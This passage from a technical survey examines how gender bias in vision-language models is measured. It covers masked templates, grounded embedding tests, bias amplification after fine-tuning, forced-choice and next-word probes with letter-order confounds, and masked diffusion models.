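| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 |

The average probability is 0.50 with either word. If the tester keeps only the images where the model preferred the stereotype with "sister", images 1 and 2 remain, and both have positive shifts. The vision shift has the same problem, because images with a high probability for "sister" will often have a high probability for "sibling" too. Calculating both shifts for all the anti-stereotypical images would avoid this bias.

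### A protocol for a joint test

For a masked model, the following procedure would measure the effects of image and word and show whether they compound:

1. Collect photographs that each show one person with a clearly visible object, in matched pairs of a woman and a man if possible. Include several neutral objects, such as boxes and bottles.
2. Use several templates, at least one of which refers to "the woman in the photo" or "the man in the photo".
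3. Run every photograph with "woman", "man" and "person". Also run the three captions without an image. This gives the four combinations and the neutral ones, with the same photographs throughout.
4. Choose the scale before looking at the results. Log probability is a sensible default, because the other association scores use it.
5. For each photograph, subtract the log-probability of the object with "man" from its log-probability with "woman". The average difference for photographs of women minus the average for photographs of men is the interaction.
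6. Subtract the average interaction of the neutral objects, which estimates the general effect of a conflict. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole photographs, or whole pairs if they are matched.
7. Publish the average probability and log-probability for every combination and object, with the signs of all effects. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical research, describes a similar layout for studies of two risk factors. Readers can then check whether a claim of compounding holds on both scales.

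## Whether the scores agree with other measures and with later behaviour

Few people use VL-BERT for template tasks such as guessing who is carrying a purse, so a template score is more useful if it agrees with other measures of the same association or predicts what the model does after training for a practical task.

### Comparing vectors instead of filling gaps

*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) extended WEAT to models that take images. WEAT compares word vectors, but in these models a word's vector also depends on the picture, so Ross and colleagues paired every caption with a picture. Grounded-WEAT uses captions of one word, and Grounded-SEAT uses short sentences such as "Here is a man".

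Let s(w, A, B) be the average similarity of the word w to the captions in A minus its average similarity to those in B. Suppose A contains captions about lawyers and B captions about teachers, with a subscript for the gender of the people in the pictures. The tests answer three questions:

1. **Do the vectors contain social biases?** Compare "man" and "woman" over all the pictures: s(man, A_m ∪ A_f, B_m ∪ B_f) − s(woman, A_m ∪ A_f, B_m ∪ B_f).
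2. **Can pictures that contradict a stereotype weaken it?** Compare "man" only with pictures of men in both jobs, and "woman" only with pictures of women in both jobs: s(man, A_m, B_m) − s(woman, A_f, B_f).
3. **Do the biases come from language or vision?** Keep the word and swap the pictures: ½ × ( |s(man, A_m, B_m) − s(man, A_f, B_f)| + |s(woman, A_f, B_f) − s(woman, A_m, B_m)| ).

The full versions use several words per gender and turn the result into an effect size, as WEAT does. The 10,228 pictures came from COCO, Conceptual Captions and Google Images. COCO and Conceptual Captions supplied enough pictures for only two of the tests, both about gender, because their pictures showed too little variety of people for the others.

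Ross and colleagues tested VisualBERT and ViLBERT, a dual-stream model trained on Conceptual Captions. They found biases at least as strong as those reported for text-only models, and pictures that contradicted a stereotype did little to weaken these biases. Swapping the pictures rarely had a significant effect, so they concluded that language influences the biases more than images do.

Their own results include a large exception in the occupation test, where swapping the pictures gave ViLBERT an effect size of 0.01 for sentences with Google pictures but 1.80 for sentences with pictures from Conceptual Captions. Some of the reported effect sizes are also negative, which the third formula can't produce, so the calculation must have differed from the formula.

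### The revised conclusion

In 2021, Ross and colleagues published a revised version that added LXMERT and VL-BERT. Their new conclusion was that biases came from "a mixture of language and vision", with language dominating in VL-BERT. Some numbers also changed a lot. For example, ViLBERT's effect size for occupations, with the same kind of sentences and Google pictures, fell from 1.82 to 0.95.

The revised results also give a less uniform answer to the second question. These are the effect sizes for whole sentences with Google pictures, where a positive number is a stereotypical association:

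| Model | Occupations, all pictures | Occupations, matching gender | Career and family, all pictures | Career and family, matching gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 0.77 | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.57 |
| ViLBERT | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| LXMERT | 1.32 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| VL-BERT | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 1.57 |

Pairing images of women with the "woman" captions and images of men with the "man" captions more than halved the occupation bias in three models. In the career and family test, the same pairing raised the effect size in three models.

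To separate the effects of language and vision, Ross and colleagues also masked either the relevant words or the image regions that contained people. In ViLBERT, the effect size for occupations was 1.08 with the words masked, 0.91 with the people masked, and 0.95 with the full input. Either language or vision was enough to produce the association, so the question of which one it comes from may have no answer in this case.

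The evidence that language dominates in VL-BERT comes mainly from the tests about race. For example, VL-BERT's association of European American names with pleasant words was 0.95 with the people masked and −0.01 with the words masked. In the gender tests for occupations and for career and family, its sentence scores were close to zero before any masking, so there was almost no bias to trace to language or vision.

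The effect size can mislead because it can be large even when the difference between the groups is small. If every male word had an association of 0.5001 and every female word one of 0.5000, the difference would be 0.0001 and the standard deviation 0.00005, giving an effect size of 2, the maximum for groups of equal size. Some of VL-BERT's results are as high as 1.99, which means that the two groups hardly overlap, but the difference between them could still be tiny.

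### Models, inputs or measures

Images played a larger role in the mask-head studies. Zhang and colleagues found that the image had a larger effect than the word in ALBEF, TCL and ViLT, and Srinivasan and Bisk found that both mattered in VL-BERT.

The choice of models could explain part of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues tested none of the models that Ross and colleagues used. Half of the 2020 evidence also came from VisualBERT, which showed no sign of recognising gender in photographs when Malik and Johansson tested it. A model that barely uses the picture will appear dominated by language under any measure.

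The inputs also differed. Ross and colleagues swapped one set of ordinary pictures for another, while Zhang and colleagues optimised changes to the pixels, which gave the image an advantage.

I think the measure itself probably matters as well, because Ross and colleagues leave the word visible and a fill-in-the-blank test hides it.

The vector for "lawyer" starts as that word's own vector, and the picture can only adjust it. A masked position starts with no such information, so the picture has more influence over what fills it. The revised results fit this explanation. When the pictures matched the gender of the word, the occupation bias in ViLBERT's sentence vectors fell from 0.95 to 0.22, but in the individual word vectors it fell only from 1.53 to 1.46.

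Zhang and colleagues object to cosine measures because a word's vector changes with the image and the text. But the probability of a hidden word changes with them too, which is a reason to average either measure over many inputs.

VL-BERT is the only model tested with both approaches, and the two studies used different words, purses and beer in one and occupations in the other. A direct comparison would run both measures on the same models, photographs and words. If the image had a larger effect in every model when the word was hidden, the difference in measures would explain the disagreement. If the effect depended mostly on the model, the choice of measure would matter less.

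Other kinds of bias test disagree in similar ways. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same language models differently. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that even the direction of a model's bias depended on the dataset and task.

### Bias amplification

Cabello and colleagues tested whether bias before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task, such as answering questions about photographs) predicts bias afterwards. To measure bias before fine-tuning, they gave the models 2,275 images from COCO and 2,941 from Conceptual Captions, and had them fill in masked gendered words in the captions.

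They scored the predictions by bias amplification, a measure that Wang and Russakovsky proposed in 2021:

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A| × |T|)) × Σ [ y × Δ − (1 − y) × Δ ],

where the sum runs over every gender a in A (male, female and neutral) and every object t in T, here the 100 nouns that most often accompany gendered words. For captions, Δ is the share of gender a among the model's predictions for captions with object t, minus its share in the data. The value of y is 1 if a and t occur together more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. A positive score means that the predictions exaggerate the associations in the data, and a negative one means that they understate them.

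Here is an invented example with only two genders, in which half of all the people are men:

| Object | Men in the data | Men in the predictions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboard | 60% | 70% | +0.10 |
| Umbrella | 40% | 50% | −0.10 |

The model predicts "man" too often for both objects, which strengthens one association and weakens the other, so the average is zero. A model can therefore score near zero even if it predicts men too often overall.

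### Before and after fine-tuning

Cabello and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each model for one extra pass through a dataset (an epoch) with gender-neutral captions. For example, "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". They raised the chance of a neutral caption from 15% at the start to 100% at the end, to keep the model from suddenly losing what it had learned.

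They tested LXMERT, ALBEF and the generative model BLIP, which has no score before fine-tuning because it was not trained on masked words. For the original LXMERT, they fine-tuned each version six times on VQAv2 and GQA, two sets of questions about images. The table gives averages and standard deviations over those runs:

| Bias amplification | Original LXMERT | After the neutral epoch |
|---|---|---|
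| Before fine-tuning, COCO captions | −0.0359 | −0.0008 |
| VQAv2, men | −0.0311 ± 0.0057 | −0.0301 ± 0.0031 |
| VQAv2, women | −0.0497 ± 0.0053 | −0.0538 ± 0.0034 |
| GQA, men | −0.0192 ± 0.0071 | −0.0227 ± 0.0036 |
| GQA, women | −0.0477 ± 0.0088 | −0.0528 ± 0.0106 |

Before fine-tuning, the neutral epoch almost eliminated the difference between LXMERT's predictions and the data, but it had no clear effect after fine-tuning. Across all their models, Cabello and colleagues found no consistent link between the results before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that the two are independent.

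One likely reason is that fine-tuning LXMERT to answer questions adds a new output layer, so the mask head no longer produces the answer. The task's training data can also introduce new associations.

"Independent" is still a strong word for this evidence. The score before fine-tuning measures how objects affect the predicted gender, while the score afterwards measures how the gender in a question affects the answer, and these two directions can give different results even in a single model. The conclusion also comes from comparing trends in a few models, most of which Cabello and colleagues fine-tuned only once per task. And because they hid gendered words in captions, the result doesn't directly cover template scores that hide the entity.

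It is also unclear whether the neutral epoch reduced bias. LXMERT's score moved up towards zero, so its predictions matched the associations in the data more closely. The change in ALBEF's score depended on the captions. On COCO, the score of its larger version went from −0.0742 to −0.0517 after an epoch on neutral COCO captions, and to −0.0792 after one on neutral Conceptual Captions.

### Gaps in accuracy

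Bias amplification describes a pattern in the predictions, while group disparity measures who gets worse results. Cabello and colleagues define it as the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of the three groups. They report that the neutral epoch reduced it on VQAv2 for every kind of model, but most of that reduction has little to do with men and women:

| Model on VQAv2 | Gap across three groups, before | After | Men minus women, before | After |
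|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, original | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| LXMERT, Conceptual Captions | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| ALBEF, larger version | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| BLIP | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The ALBEF row uses neutral captions from COCO. In the original LXMERT, accuracy on questions with neutral words such as "person" rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, which closed most of the gap, but the difference between men and women grew slightly. Training on neutral words is a plausible cause of the improvement, but Cabello and colleagues attribute most of this model's overall gain in accuracy to the additional training, regardless of which captions were used.

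Results on other tasks were mixed. The gap narrowed in five of seven comparisons when the models searched for an image to fit a caption, but widened in four of seven when they searched for a caption to fit an image.

Some of these changes come from very few examples. On NLVR2, where models judge whether a sentence correctly describes two images, BLIP's gap grew from 6.0 to 10.9 points. Its accuracy on sentences about women fell from 77.8% to 73.7%, which is only four more errors in 99 sentences.

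### Why other studies reach different answers

Studies of text-only models had already found similar results. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to identify people's occupations from their biographies. Some bias measures correlated strongly with bias on that task, but others, such as CrowS-Pairs, correlated less strongly. Kurita and colleagues found a weak link between male-leaning topics and pronoun resolution, but they compared texts within one model.

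Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found a much closer link in two versions of CLIP and in BLIP-2. For each photograph of a face, they measured whether its vector was closer to those of pleasant or unpleasant words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched the face and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the words in them. Across 114 such analyses, covering six combinations of race and gender, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.83.

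They attribute the contrast with Cabello and colleagues to fine-tuning, since their own models went straight from pretraining to retrieval. That is plausible, but the two measurements are also closely related, because both use the same similarities between vectors. The correlations also compare items within one model, such as different faces, so they show that a face with a more negative score retrieves more negative words, but not that a model with a higher bias score treats people worse.

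*From Global to Local* (2025) compared models by connecting different versions of CLIP to the same language model and training only a small network between them, with identical data and settings. None of the bias measures had a consistently strong correlation with bias in the combined system. So an image encoder's bias score may not predict how the larger system behaves, even when the encoder stays unchanged.

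### What would justify each use

A score that fails to predict task errors can still reveal representational harm. If an app suggests words for a photo caption directly from the mask head, users see the model's predictions without any fine-tuning. To establish this harm, the tester would need to show that stereotyped words appear among the suggestions for realistic photographs and that people find them demeaning. A bias score alone is not enough, because a word with a probability of 0.002 for women and 0.001 for men has a bias score of 0.69, but users would probably never see it.

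The score may also help identify where an association comes from. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) applies this approach to the internal vectors of a recent model. The associations were similar before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour to what its developers want, so they probably arose in pretraining. They differed from the model's associations for occupation names without an image, and the study concludes that they originate in the vision encoder. This conclusion is less secure than the one about pretraining, because removing the image can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

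Changing the suspected cause would give stronger evidence for a diagnosis. If captions are the cause, training on altered captions should move the score in the predicted direction over several runs, while the same amount of training on the original captions should not.

Showing that the scores predict task errors requires the most evidence. Researchers would need to score many models before fine-tuning, fine-tune each one several times, and compare the scores with differences in error rates between men and women on questions about the same objects. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 with seven models, but only 0.36 with 30. Researchers would also need to account for overall ability. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) examined 131 CLIP models and found that those that performed better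 on tasks often had stronger biases, so a model could have a high bias score and still make fewer errors for everyone.

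## Using the design on models that generate text

The generative models that have replaced the older encoders have no mask head, so a tester has to rewrite the template before comparing a man with a woman. Each way of rewriting it measures something slightly different.

### From a gap to the next word

A generative model predicts each token from the image and the tokens before it. The template "The person is carrying a [MASK]." is easy to convert because its gap comes at the end. The tester gives the model a photograph and the words "The person is carrying a", then records the probability that the next word is "purse". The tester calculates the bias score B(E) from that probability as before.

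The two probabilities differ slightly, however. In the masked template, the full stop shows that the sentence ends with the missing word. Without the full stop, the model may give some probability to adjectives such as "small" or "red" that could come before "purse". If it mentioned colour more often for women's purses than for men's, "purse" would be less probable as the next word for women, even if the model were equally likely to mention a purse for both. The tester can check how much probability goes to adjectives for each gender. Words of several tokens cause less trouble than in the masked template, because the tester multiplies the tokens' probabilities in order and the input doesn't reveal how many tokens there are.

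If the gap is in the middle, as in "The woman put her [MASK] on the table", the tester has to score whole sentences:

ln p(sentence | I) = Σ ln p(w_t | I, all words before w_t).

This sum is the sentence's actual log-probability, unlike a masked model's pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester scores the sentence once with each candidate word, such as "purse", "briefcase" and "box". Dividing the probability of the "purse" sentence by the total probability of all the candidate sentences gives the probability of "purse" in the gap, assuming one of the candidates fills it.

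Comparing whole sentences between genders is riskier because the scores for "The woman is carrying a purse" and "The man is carrying a purse" also include the probability of "woman" or "man", which depends mostly on who is in the photograph. The tester should add up only the log-probabilities of the words after the gendered word.

An instruction-trained model asked to complete the sentence may begin its answer with "The image shows", in which case the next word after the prompt is not the missing one. With an open model, the tester can instead place "The person is carrying a" at the start of the model's own answer.

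### The same template as a forced choice

The tester can turn the template into a forced-choice question, "What is the person in the photo carrying? (A) a purse (B) a briefcase", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters.

In the next-word version, the model can choose any word, whereas the forced choice limits it to "purse" or "briefcase". The forced choice can therefore show that a model picks the wrong bag for a man, but not whether it would have mentioned a bag at all.

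The order of the options matters because many models favour one letter. Let d be the model's preference for "purse" over "briefcase" in log odds, and c its preference for the letter A over B. The log odds of A over B are c + d when the purse is option A, and c − d when it is option B. Asking in both orders and taking half the difference gives d, which removes the letter preference.

Averaging probabilities over the two orders does not remove the effect of a letter preference. Suppose d, the model's preference for the purse in log-odds, is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men. Without a letter preference, the model chooses the purse with a probability of 62% for women and 38% for men, a gap of 24 points. If the letter preference c is 4, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points in each order, and so also in the average, although d has not changed.

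Newer models may have weaker preferences for particular answer letters. *Melange* (2026) found only a mild preference when it tested models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about generated pictures.

### Refusals and default answers

Safety training can lead a model to refuse a question about gender or to choose a neutral option such as "unknown". *Melange* uses the share of neutral answers as a measure of fairness, which is reasonable when the picture doesn't contain the answer. But a model that usually refuses may still be strongly biased when it does answer.

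Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ModSCAN*, give an example. They tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM in two ways, to separate bias from the image and bias from the text:

- **Visual test.** The model saw a man's face and a woman's face side by side, matched for age and race, and had to give the location of the nurse, for example.
- **Language test.** The model saw a picture without people, such as a luxury car, and had to complete "The owner of this car is a" with "male" or "female", listed in random order.

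Cropping photographs to the face removes most of the differences in clothing and background between photographs of men and women, though hair, make-up and expression remain. The two tests measure different things, so a higher score on the visual test doesn't mean that images contribute more bias than text.

The bias score is the average distance of the male share from 50%, multiplied by the share of usable answers. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. These are the gender results of the language test:

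| Model | All answers | Usable answers only | All answers, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.091 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.018 |
| CogVLM | 0.233 | 0.303 | 0.053 |

MiniGPT-v2 has the lowest score over all answers, but only because about half of its answers were unusable. Among usable answers, it was more biased than LLaVA-1.5.

Jiang and colleagues added the blank image because CogVLM chose "male" for nearly all owners of luxury cars and nearly all owners of dilapidated ones. This pattern could have reflected a default preference for "male" rather than a stereotype about cars. With a blank white image, CogVLM chose "male" only 4 percentage points more often than "female" on most questions, and LLaVA-1.5 chose "female" 6 points more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret these differences as slight default gender preferences.

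A preference for a position in the list is a more likely explanation. CogVLM's difference was exactly 4 points on 12 of the 14 questions, and LLaVA-1.5's was exactly 6 points on 10 of them. We would expect identical values if each model always took the first option, or always the second, and the random order happened to put "male" there slightly more or less than half the time. Randomising the order makes such a model look unbiased, so testers should report the results for each order separately.

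LLaVA-1.5 showed one clear default when given a blank image. Asked about "the person who climbs this mountain", it chose "male" 81% of the time. With a picture of a mountain, it chose "male" 100% of the time.

Good results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. *StereoTales* (2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ, a text-only test in which the correct answer is often "unknown". But the paper found harmful stereotypes in the open-ended writing of all 23 language models it tested.

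If a closed model returns text without probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 answers, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is precise enough for a forced choice between two bags. A next-word probe would need far more answers, since a word with a probability of 0.2% would appear only about once in 500.

### Editing the person's gender

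In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the two pictures in each comparison as similar as they could. An image generator drew a person at work, such as a female chief executive, and an editing model then followed the instruction "turn her into a male". Filters kept only pairs in which each picture showed one person of the intended gender.

For each picture, the model chose between the correct occupation and a similar one dominated by the other gender, such as chief executive and executive secretary. There are three versions of the test:

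1. **Image and text.** The picture and the question both change, as in "What is the female's occupation in this image?"
2. **Image only.** The picture changes, and the question refers to "the person".
3. **Text only.** The question changes, and a grey shape covers the person in the picture.

The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions about 177 occupations. For a male-dominated occupation m and a female-dominated one f, the bias score is

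½ × { [ p(m | man) − p(m | woman) ] − [ p(f | man) − p(f | woman) ] },

where each probability is that of the correct answer. A positive score is a stereotypical association. If a model recognised chief executives with a probability of 0.80 for men and 0.60 for women, and secretaries with 0.50 for men and 0.70 for women, the score would be 0.20. The overall score of a model is the average absolute value over 486 pairs of occupations.

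Across 15 open models and the three versions, the overall score averaged 3.1 percentage points. Dentists and dental hygienists had the largest score of any pair, at 37 points. The bias for each occupation correlated with its gender ratio in US labour statistics, at 0.68 on average. Xiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro on ten strongly biased pairs, using only their answers, and found nearly three times as much bias in Gemini-Pro as in GPT-4o. The journal version, *GenderBias-VL* (2025), extends the test to 19 open models and again reports widespread bias.

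Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more biased, but letter preferences could explain much of this pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 52% accuracy, but its accuracy differed by 96 points between the two orders of the options. It must have been right almost every time in one order and about 4% of the time in the other, so it nearly always chose the same letter. Its bias score in the first version was 1.85 points, close to the 1.8 in the invented example with a strong letter preference.

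The other models fit this explanation. In the first version, the five models whose accuracy changed by less than 25 points between orders had bias scores of 4.1 to 7.0. The ten whose accuracy changed by more than 50 points had scores of 0.2 to 4.2. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly excluded some LLaVA-1.6 models from its exam questions because their near-random accuracy made their bias look misleadingly low.

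Letter preferences may also affect a finding about the source of the bias, because a model that nearly always gives the same letter can hardly reflect its encoder's biases. The image-only and text-only scores of occupations correlated at 0.77, but the image encoders' scores correlated at only 0.26 with those of the complete models. Xiao and colleagues infer that the language model shapes both kinds of bias. However, the correlation with the encoder was 0.00 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.52 for InternLM-XComposer2, which had little letter preference.

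Edited pictures remove many of the differences in background and pose that affected the older tests, and the large number of pictures reduces the influence of any single one. Editing may still change clothes along with gender. The benchmark also never pairs a picture of a man with a question about a woman, so it lacks the half of a two-by-two design in which picture and text conflict.

### Pictures that do not show gender

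In the older tests, a model could often see whether the person was a man or a woman. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* removed that information by using generated pictures of faceless or covered figures at work, with 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. Asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. The study then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" These are the shares of "male" answers:

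| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

A test based only on descriptions would have found almost no bias in the two Qwen models or InternVL2.5. The forced choice avoids that problem, but its question always lists "male" first, so a preference for the first option could raise every number in the table. Such a preference could not explain why nurses and hairdressers differ so much. The figures may also look slightly male to a viewer, and only one person checked them for visible signs of gender.

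To look inside the models, the study compared the vectors of image patches with those of 21 male and 21 female words. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the patch vectors were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this difference largely disappeared by the last layer. For firefighters, the patch vectors stayed closer to the male words throughout.

An intervention on Qwen2-VL suggests that the female lean affects the answers. It took the image vectors in one middle layer and removed the direction that separates female from male words. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. With 20 pictures per occupation, these are changes of seven and four answers.

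Clothing also affects the results. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the lean toward female. Hiding the face therefore leaves the influence of clothing, which also complicated the older photograph tests.

### Replacing a layer's activity

Zhao and colleagues tried to locate the part of a model that responds to a gendered word. They tested eight models, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and InternVL3.5, on 500 examples each from FACET and COCO. For a photograph of a male nurse, the procedure is:

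1. Ask "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" and save the activity of one layer.
2. Ask about a female nurse instead, and record the score for "yes".
3. Ask about a female nurse again, but replace that layer's activity with a mixture of its activity under both questions. Record how much the score changes.

Using the same photograph for both questions removes all differences between pictures. But the second question conflicts with the photograph, so its correct answer is "no". A drop in the score for "yes" may only mean that the model recognises the nurse's gender. To measure bias, the tester would have to compare the drop between men and women or between occupations.

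In LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET photographs, replacing the activity of the first language layer accounted for 33% of the total effect, and replacing that of the last layer accounted for 65%. Zhao and colleagues also report about 34% for layers of the vision encoder. This is puzzling because the encoder processes the photograph before the model combines it with the question, so its activity should be identical for both questions and replacing it should change nothing. In InstructBLIP, the corresponding values were close to zero, as expected. The LLaVA result needs an explanation before anyone uses it as evidence about bias in the vision encoder.

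Zhao and colleagues then weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B to test whether the layers with the largest effects in the diagnosis were the best places to reduce bias. The correlation between a layer's effect and the change in bias score was 0.33, but with six layers it would need to be about 0.81 to be significant. Weakening the middle language layer, which had the second-largest effect, changed the score by only 0.003, compared with 0.18 for the last language layer. The score is also hard to interpret because its formula gives the average probability of "yes" to the question with the wrong gender, yet Zhao and colleagues count an increase as a reduction in bias.

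### Predicting "his" or "her"

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* uses a true next-word probe. It gives six models a photograph from VisoGender and the beginning of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", then compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The prompt has no answer options whose order could affect the result, and the model cannot refuse. Both words may be improbable after "The doctor and", however, so the certainty check for masked templates is useful here too.

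The bias score is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women. On pictures of one person, it was −27.5 points for MiniCPM-o 2.6, which made more errors on women, and +13.0 for Phi-3.5-vision. The other four models were within 4.4 points of zero. With 69 pictures per gender, one error changes the score by 1.4 points, so each of those four scores reflects a difference of at most three errors.

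The study also placed up to eight examples with correct answers before the question, a technique called in-context learning. Eight examples of women moved MiniCPM's score from −27.5 to +27.2. On pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, compared with 9.7% after eight examples of women. Testers who use examples to teach a model a template's format should therefore balance the genders shown or use examples without people.

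The examples had almost no effect on the accuracy gap when three of the models answered questions about photographs. The study concludes that gendered examples affect bias only if the answer contains gendered words. That conclusion may be too broad, because the questions tested the models' accuracy, not whether they associated particular objects with men or women. A next-word probe for "purse" after examples of women would be a more direct test.

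Like Malik and Johansson's gender test, this probe mainly measures whether a model recognises the person's gender. It also uses ordinary photographs, so it is still subject to the background effects that Hirota and colleagues measured.

### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, a recent kind of text generator, return to predicting masked words. They start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps. The tester can read the probabilities at any position in a single pass, as with BERT.

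Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, did this with LLaDA and Dream, two text-only models. They asked for stories about people in 60 occupations and read the probabilities of female and male pronouns at the position where the first pronoun was most likely to appear. They then generated stories one token at a time, with settings that should follow the model's probabilities exactly. The share of female characters in these stories closely matched the earlier pronoun probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

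With LLaDA's default settings, the stories were very different. The model gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but only 21% of its stories about managers had one. Che and colleagues identify two causes:

- **Which words the model keeps.** At each step, LLaDA draws a word for every masked position and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, a drawn "she" is less likely to be kept, so the more probable gender gains.
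- **Which words come first.** The model fills in the positions it is most confident about before it reaches the pronoun, and the resulting context tends to make a man more likely.

*Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a question-answering test covering 11 social categories. Across 24 settings for generating text, the bias scores of LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream each varied by more than 40%, and the ranking of the three models changed.

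No published study appears to have tested gender bias in masked diffusion models that take images. A tester could give such a model the template "The person is carrying a [MASK]" unchanged and calculate the language-context and visual-context scores as for VL-BERT. To find out what users would see, the tester would also have to generate complete captions and report the generation settings.
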